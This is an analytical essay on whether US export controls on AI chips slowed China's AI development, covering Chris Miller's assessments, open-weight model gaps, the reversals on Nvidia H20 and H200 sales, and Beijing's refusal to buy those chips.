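When assessing chipmaking, Miller had asked where China would have been without the controls, but for AI models he asked only how far China was behind the United States. With unlimited chips, Chinese laboratories might have caught up or even taken the lead, so the controls could have had a real effect even if the gap stayed small and steady. The benchmarks show that China made very good models despite the controls, but not how good those models would have been without them.

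Miller thought the chip shortage might matter more for serving models to users than for building them. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek restricted access to its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Miller presumed DeepSeek lacked the chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent Cloud, had also suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive.

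But media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were unused, which Miller found puzzling. He pointed out that many medium-sized data centres were not stable enough to run models for many users, and that state-owned companies often managed theirs very badly. He also said the controls might have made the waste worse. By showing Beijing that AI chips were important, they may have encouraged state companies to buy chips for political reasons. He admitted that the evidence for this was weak.

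Idle chips in a badly run data centre are of little use to DeepSeek, so there could be a shortage and a surplus of chips at the same time. If so, bad management rather than American policy caused some of the shortage. The Asia Society article describes a later case. The Chinese developer Zhipu limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of their previous daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Yet McGuire says every American AI company is short of computing power too. We'd expect a queue for chips in any country where demand for AI is growing this fast.

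### Data centres outside China

Miller found only one attempt to put Huawei's AI chips into data centres abroad, an announced deal for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia that the Malaysian government later retracted. He called Huawei a negligible player outside China, where AI infrastructure ran overwhelmingly on Western chips. Huawei could not make enough chips for Chinese customers, who still wanted to buy American ones. Miller gave the controls only part of the credit, because Nvidia also had better chips and much more software.

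China can also gain influence through its AI models, however. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The Asia Society article puts Chinese models at nearly 30 per cent of the world's use of open-source AI. A company in Indonesia can build its business on an Alibaba model and run it entirely on Nvidia chips. Miller's measure of infrastructure would count that company as an American success, although its reliance on a Chinese model also gives China influence.

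### Did the gap in models widen after 2025?

Miller listed four uncertainties that would shape the controls' future effects, including how quickly China could expand its own chip production and whether smuggling could continue on a large scale. The speed of China's expansion depended partly on whether Washington cut off the foreign tools and materials that Huawei's suppliers could still buy.

He was also unsure how scaling laws would develop. AI companies had been shifting emphasis from the initial training of a model to the computing it does while answering. If that continued, Chinese companies might keep building excellent models but struggle to offer them to many users. Finally, the economic gains from AI might come mainly from products for particular industries instead of more capable general models. Miller thought China was better placed in that case, because such products might need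 less computing power.

Miller allowed that American companies might pull ahead over the next year or two as they built far larger clusters of chips, although the previous three years suggested otherwise. The hardware gap has remained large. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's main AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, and put its computing power at roughly 7 per cent of what the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has.

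The models have stayed much closer than that. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model (one that users cannot download) that scored at least as high. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on its release in November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although no export control limits Amazon's supply of chips. Access to chips alone does not determine how good these models are.

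Other comparisons are less favorable to China. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag of such models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026 Epoch found that the best open-weight model, also Chinese, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That test covered only one skill, so it does not prove that the overall gap is widening. Britain's AI Security Institute found the cybersecurity gap narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

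Benchmarks may also make Chinese models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. Miller relied on published benchmarks and wrote only six months later, so he probably underestimated the American lead, though even the largest of these estimates is under a year.

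### How Moonshot kept up

Moonshot seems to have depended on restricted chips, so its success is weaker evidence than it looks that a Chinese company can do without them. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip barred to Chinese companies, and of using more such servers in Thailand. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, he said Moonshot had "likely" trained its models on them. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

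People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres could cause that loss.

Chinese developers have also benefited from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one, saving some of the computing and expense. Kratsios said Moonshot had done this with Anthropic's Fable model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the practice could undercut the chip controls. The Business Times reported that the next flagship model from Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was delayed, partly because American companies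 had become better at preventing distillation.

Miller showed that the leaky controls had not slowed Chinese models much. It doesn't follow that Chinese laboratories could have done as well if the controls had kept the chips from them.

### Had the controls failed?

Critics of the policy at CSIS accept that it set China back for a time, but call it "at best a short-term palliative". Like Miller, they think controls work better on chipmaking tools, which are heavy, few and hard to maintain, than on chips, which are small and easy to hide. Miller did not think the controls had made China better at achieving self-sufficiency. CSIS disagrees, arguing that the controls provoked an all-out national effort and that Chinese products only need to be "nearly as good" to win customers and pay for further research.

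Some of CSIS's examples are persuasive, such as a Huawei phone with 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones. Others are far from mass production. In March 2025 researchers at Peking University announced a transistor that they said could run 40 per cent faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices, but a laboratory result is little evidence that China can make billions of them cheaply.

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 and began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. He agrees that they are hurting China's chip supply, but he thinks a lead of three to six months in models matters less than how quickly companies and armed forces put AI to use. He also thinks the controls lost the United States a possible partner in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states, because Washington could hardly offer to work with China on this while trying to deny it the chips.

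McGuire answers that the Biden administration considered this and saw no chance of it. He thinks that Chinese officials regard arms control as a trick that helped America win the Cold War, and that managing the technology jointly would have been far riskier than leading it. He says the controls were always meant to hurt more over time, as each new generation of models needed more chips. He concedes that faster adoption might make up for a short lag, but not for one of 18 to 24 months.

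Miller agrees with McGuire that the controls gave the United States a commanding position in AI hardware, and with Mallaby that by 2025 this had not produced a commanding lead in models. He makes more modest claims for the controls than many of their supporters do. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Western controls on the Soviet Union, quotes his view that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears". The study argues that such a delay will be worth less against China, because the Soviet Union acquired a good deal of Western technology but used it poorly, while Chinese companies use it well.

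Miller's three measures leave out the downsides of the controls. CSIS includes lost sales for American and allied companies, which fund their research from those sales, and Mallaby includes the lost chance of cooperation. Because of these downsides, a policy could do well on all three measures and still not be worthwhile.

McGuire's case rests on his prediction that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power at home to train a leading model in a reasonable time, provided the United States does not sell it many chips.

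## Should the United States sell Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China?

That condition was already in doubt when McGuire stated it. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, reversed that decision three months later, and then approved sales of the far more powerful H200. In August Miller was mostly laying out the arguments and asking questions, but by December he was close to opposing the sales.

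### A ban, a reversal and a fee

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the October 2023 limits and sold it in China from early 2024. On 9 April 2025 the administration told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the White House had assured it of licences.

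In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent. In December he approved sales of the H200 to China for a fee of 25 per cent.

Officials gave conflicting reasons for the July reversal. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that they said the April ban had been a bargaining chip all along. Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted the ban in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

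A Lawfare podcast discussed whether the payment amounts to a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, that letting "political whim" decide what companies may sell was ruinous for export controls. Lennart Heim said he would happily sell the H20 for a real security concession, but that 15 per cent of the revenue was "just money".

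### What the H20 could do

Heim made that remark in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion with Miller and Jordan Schneider in August 2025. Trump had just called the H20 "obsolete" and said Huawei already had a similar chip. Miller asked Heim to go through the numbers.

According to Heim, the H20 has about one-seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which makes it a poor chip for training. But the rules did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 as much as it could. The H20 has six units of high-bandwidth memory, one more than the H100, and moves four terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

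Bandwidth matters for inference because a model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If those parameters take up 70 gigabytes, a chip that reads four terabytes a second can give a single user at most about 57 tokens a second, and the 910C about 46. The advantage of higher bandwidth shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the parameters then serves all of them and computing power becomes the limit.

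Heim thought the H20 had become more valuable since its release, because newer models produce many more tokens for each answer. Developers also use those tokens to train the next models, so a chip built for inference can help with training.

The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI* reports an open letter from twenty former security officials and experts, who warned that the H20 beat the H100 at inference and would help China build autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. Nvidia replied that the chip would "not enhance anyone's military capabilities". That is hard to believe of such a useful chip, since Nvidia cannot control what a Chinese data centre runs. But the letter does not show that the Chinese military was short of chips, and neither did Miller's original case for the controls.

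Heim cared more about the number of chips sold than the quality of each chip. Forecasters expected Nvidia to sell China a million H20s, five times as many chips as Lutnick expected Huawei to make that year. A million H20s would have more than six times the total memory bandwidth of Huawei's output, but they would add much less to China's training capacity.

Unlike the H20, the H200 is good at both training and inference, because it has the same computing power as the H100 and faster memory. Trump had also talked of selling China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with 30 to 50 per cent less performance. Heim thought even that would be two or three times as good as Huawei's chip. He said each generation improves so much on the last that a chip meant to be worse has to be several times worse.

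### The case for selling

Miller thought the two sides agreed on more than they seemed to. Both wanted the United States to lead in AI, and both thought it would lose political influence if other countries came to rely on Chinese models and cloud services. They disagreed about whether to prevent this by restricting computing power to hold back Chinese AI companies or by getting China, in Lutnick's word, "addicted" to American technology.

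Lutnick, Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued for the second strategy because a ban would leave Huawei alone in one of the world's largest markets. Alibaba and Tencent would have to order chips from Huawei, which would fund its research, and programmers who switched to its software would help improve it. If Nvidia could compete, it would take away much of that money and experience, and Chinese developers would keep writing for CUDA. Bessent feared that Huawei would otherwise build a "digital Belt and Road", exporting Chinese AI infrastructure as Beijing had exported ports and railways. According to The Decoder, Huang called the April ban a "failure" that had only strengthened Huawei.

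Rhodium describes this as a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. Washington would let Nvidia sell chips about as good as those China could make, and raise the limit as Huawei improved. It would keep the restrictions on chipmaking tools so Huawei could not easily expand. Nvidia has good reason to support those restrictions, since they hold back its main Chinese competitor.

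This argument is stronger than the word "addicted" suggests. It addresses an objection Miller had never fully answered, that the controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to help domestic suppliers. It also resembles his own "sweet spot" of 2023, which depended on China continuing to buy American chips. Heim conceded that the risk depends on timing. Chips improve so quickly that an H20 sold in 2025 will matter little by 2030, so if AI has not become decisive by then, the United States will have earned the money and given up little.

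Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, later called the H200 approval "a good decision". He had also argued that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it depended on chips made there. Miller was unconvinced, because most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China go into phones and personal computers, and Chinese companies can still buy those chips. He also doubted that Xi Jinping saw AI as a race that would decide the future, because SMIC was still using much of its scarce 7-nanometre capacity for smartphone chips.

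### How addicted could China become?

Miller thought the choice between the strategies came down to how dependent China was willing to become, how dependent the United States could make it, and whether Washington could use that dependence later. He said a country that relies on EUV machines might need a decade to replace them, and asked Heim whether the same was true of AI chips.

Heim thought that selling Nvidia's chips to China would not hold back Chinese chipmakers. Moving from CUDA to Huawei's software is painful, but a company only has to do it once, as Google did when it moved to its own processors. Taking AI customers away from Huawei would not stop SMIC from improving either, because chipmakers usually use a new process for phone chips first. Heim compared Nvidia with Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China but did not prevent the rise of BYD, the Chinese carmaker.

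Another weakness of the sliding scale, according to Rhodium, is that it gives Chinese companies a reason to support Huawei even when they would rather use Nvidia. If Washington relaxes its limits whenever Huawei makes a better chip, Huawei's progress gets them better American chips. Huawei was reportedly working on software to run CUDA programs on its own processors. It had done something similar with phones, keeping its operating system compatible with Android until developers had written enough native apps. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* likewise concludes that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence.

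Miller wondered what the people who buy chips for Chinese companies would do. He suggested that a manager at Alibaba whose job is to build a good data centre might buy some Ascend chips to please the government, leave them in a closet and run everything important on Nvidia, but he admitted that data on this was hard to get. Heim thought the companies were already hedging seriously because they did not know when Washington would cut them off.

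The April ban may have been the best evidence against the addiction strategy, because it showed Chinese buyers that Washington could take the chips away at any time. That gave them good reason to look for another supplier, even an inferior one. Supporters of the sales could reply that a steady policy of selling would rebuild trust, but few Chinese companies would have counted on such a policy after the events of 2025.

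Heim's preferred compromise was to rent computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips. American firms would still earn revenue, and Washington could cut off a customer. Such rentals were legal in 2025, but the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres now requires licences for the largest ones.

### Which companies should the controls protect?

Each restriction hurts the American or allied companies that sell a product and helps those that compete with its Chinese buyers. Miller thought many people missed this. If ASML sells fewer machines to China, it loses revenue, but TSMC faces weaker competition. If Nvidia sells fewer chips there, it loses revenue too, but American cloud and AI companies gain. Until the summer of 2025, Washington had restricted both chips and chipmaking tools. Miller thought that with the H20 decision, it seemed to be moving towards allowing chip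 sales and restricting only the tools.

So he found it odd that Nvidia was lobbying hard while the big cloud companies said nothing. Heim, who had talked to people in the industry, said the companies were afraid of offending Huang, whose chips they needed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could speak out because it was moving towards chips from Google and Amazon.

Four months later, Miller reported in the Washington Post that Microsoft and Amazon had backed the GAIN AI Act, joining Anthropic, which had supported controls for years. As he described it, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving sales of high-end AI chips to China, and allowed Congress to block them. Microsoft had opposed President Biden's last major chip rule, which limited sales to most of the world. Miller thought it changed its mind because it might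 have to compete abroad with Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud services running on the best American chips.

Jim Banks, a Republican senator close to Trump, and Elizabeth Warren, one of the most left-wing Democrats, both supported the bill. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the White House lobbied against it and got it removed. Two other senators, Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons, then introduced the Safe Chips Act, which would also write limits on AI chips into law.

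Miller argued that selling the H200 was bad business for the country as well as a security risk. Trump had defended the sales by pointing to the 25 per cent fee, but Miller wrote that large technology companies often earn higher margins than that on AI services. In his view, the more customers Chinese companies win with American chips, the less profit is left for the rest of the American industry.

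The comparison is not quite fair, because the fee goes to the Treasury while a cloud company's margin goes to its shareholders. The argument also works only where American and Chinese companies compete. Microsoft may lose a sale if Alibaba uses an H200 to serve a customer in Malaysia, but it probably loses little if the customer is in Shanghai. And a policy can help Microsoft without helping the United States. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that leading AI developers support the controls because they want protection from competitors.

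Miller's argument is more useful for explaining the politics. In August he said that controlling chip sales had "no domestic constituency", but by December two of the largest companies in the world supported it.

### Beijing turns the chips down

Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, though the sellers had assumed that China would buy. Miller, in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*, noted that Trump's reversal on the H20 looked like a straightforward win for China, but that Beijing then ordered regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in the chips. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the H20 or turn it off remotely. Semafor's *Beijing warns against buying Nvidia's H20 chips* (2025) reported that by 12 August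 officials were urging companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Miller offered three explanations on ChinaTalk and thought all of them might be true. China's security services might be genuinely worried, especially since Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where chips are. Officials or people close to Huawei might want to keep the H20 from taking Huawei's customers. Or Beijing might be pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for more, such as access to high-bandwidth memory.

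Heim pointed out that the proposed location checks were meant to catch chips smuggled through countries such as Malaysia, so they had little to do with chips sold openly to China. Schneider suspected some of the complaints were for show, because the sales would be easier to defend in Washington if China seemed not to want the chips. He did not expect the warnings to stop Alibaba from buying. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst, told Gordon much the same about Chinese technology companies in general.

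In September 2025 Beijing went beyond warnings and barred major technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took the ban as a sign that China now had confidence in its own chips. Kumar and Sahu write in *Where Are They Now* that Beijing issued a directive in January 2026 to block imports of the H200, and that officials told companies not to buy it unless they had to. Lutnick said on 22 April that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because the Chinese government "has not let them buy the chips".

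For AI chips, this showed that Beijing would make companies buy worse domestic products, a question Miller had raised in 2023. The companies gave up considerable computing power. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and together these chips would have had as much computing power as about five million H20s. Kumar and Sahu call this a marginal concession compared with what American companies are building, but it was very large relative to Chinese supply. Domestic chips were also not a full substitute. DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's processors, which delayed the project, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

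Chinese companies had other ways to get American computing power, though, which made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, in *No Red Flags*), and companies could rent more abroad.

On the first of Miller's three questions, the refusal shows that China's government was not willing to become more dependent on Nvidia, whatever its companies wanted. It doesn't show whether the strategy could have worked earlier. Rhodium thought that keeping China dependent was arguably viable before October 2022 and that the controls had made it unworkable. Mueller puts more of the responsibility on Washington, which he says is building the rival it fears. Yet he also notes that Beijing had been spending billions on domestic chips and steering companies away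 from Nvidia. If Beijing would have done that even without the controls, lifting them could not have kept the market for Nvidia.

### Did a backlash stop further loosening?

In August 2025 Miller told Gordon that Congress, the media and the bureaucracy would push back against the H20 decision, and that this would "likely also discourage a further weakening of controls". He was right about the pushback. The leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China both objected to the deal, and the GAIN AI Act got further than most people expected. But he was wrong about its effect, because within four months Trump had approved the H200, a much bigger concession than the H20.

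On ChinaTalk, Miller said he thought Congress might influence Trump informally, as some Republican senators seemed to have done on Russia. But he expected the president to make more of the decisions on chips himself, especially if chips became part of trade talks with China.

Washington tightened the rules in November 2026, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation. But the tightening came fifteen months after Miller's forecast and followed new revelations about Nvidia chips reaching China, so it is poor evidence that the H20 decision caused the change. A summit in Shenzhen had just ended without extending the October 2025 trade truce between the two countries when Miller wrote *The chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, 2026). He expected AI supply chains, from chipmaking tools to rare earths, to become the main area of conflict.

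In early December, as Congress questioned Huang about chips diverted to China, Miller discussed Nvidia's business there with Sullivan and Jon Finer, another former Biden official, on their podcast. He said AI chips were not "just about market share" but about what would drive national power over the coming decades. According to The Long Game's *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026), he also argued that the controls had seriously limited China's AI development. As evidence, it quotes his earlier claim that without the controls, China would trail only Taiwan in leading-edge chipmaking. That claim is about manufacturing chips, and in his 2025 assessment Miller had found that the controls had little effect on AI models.
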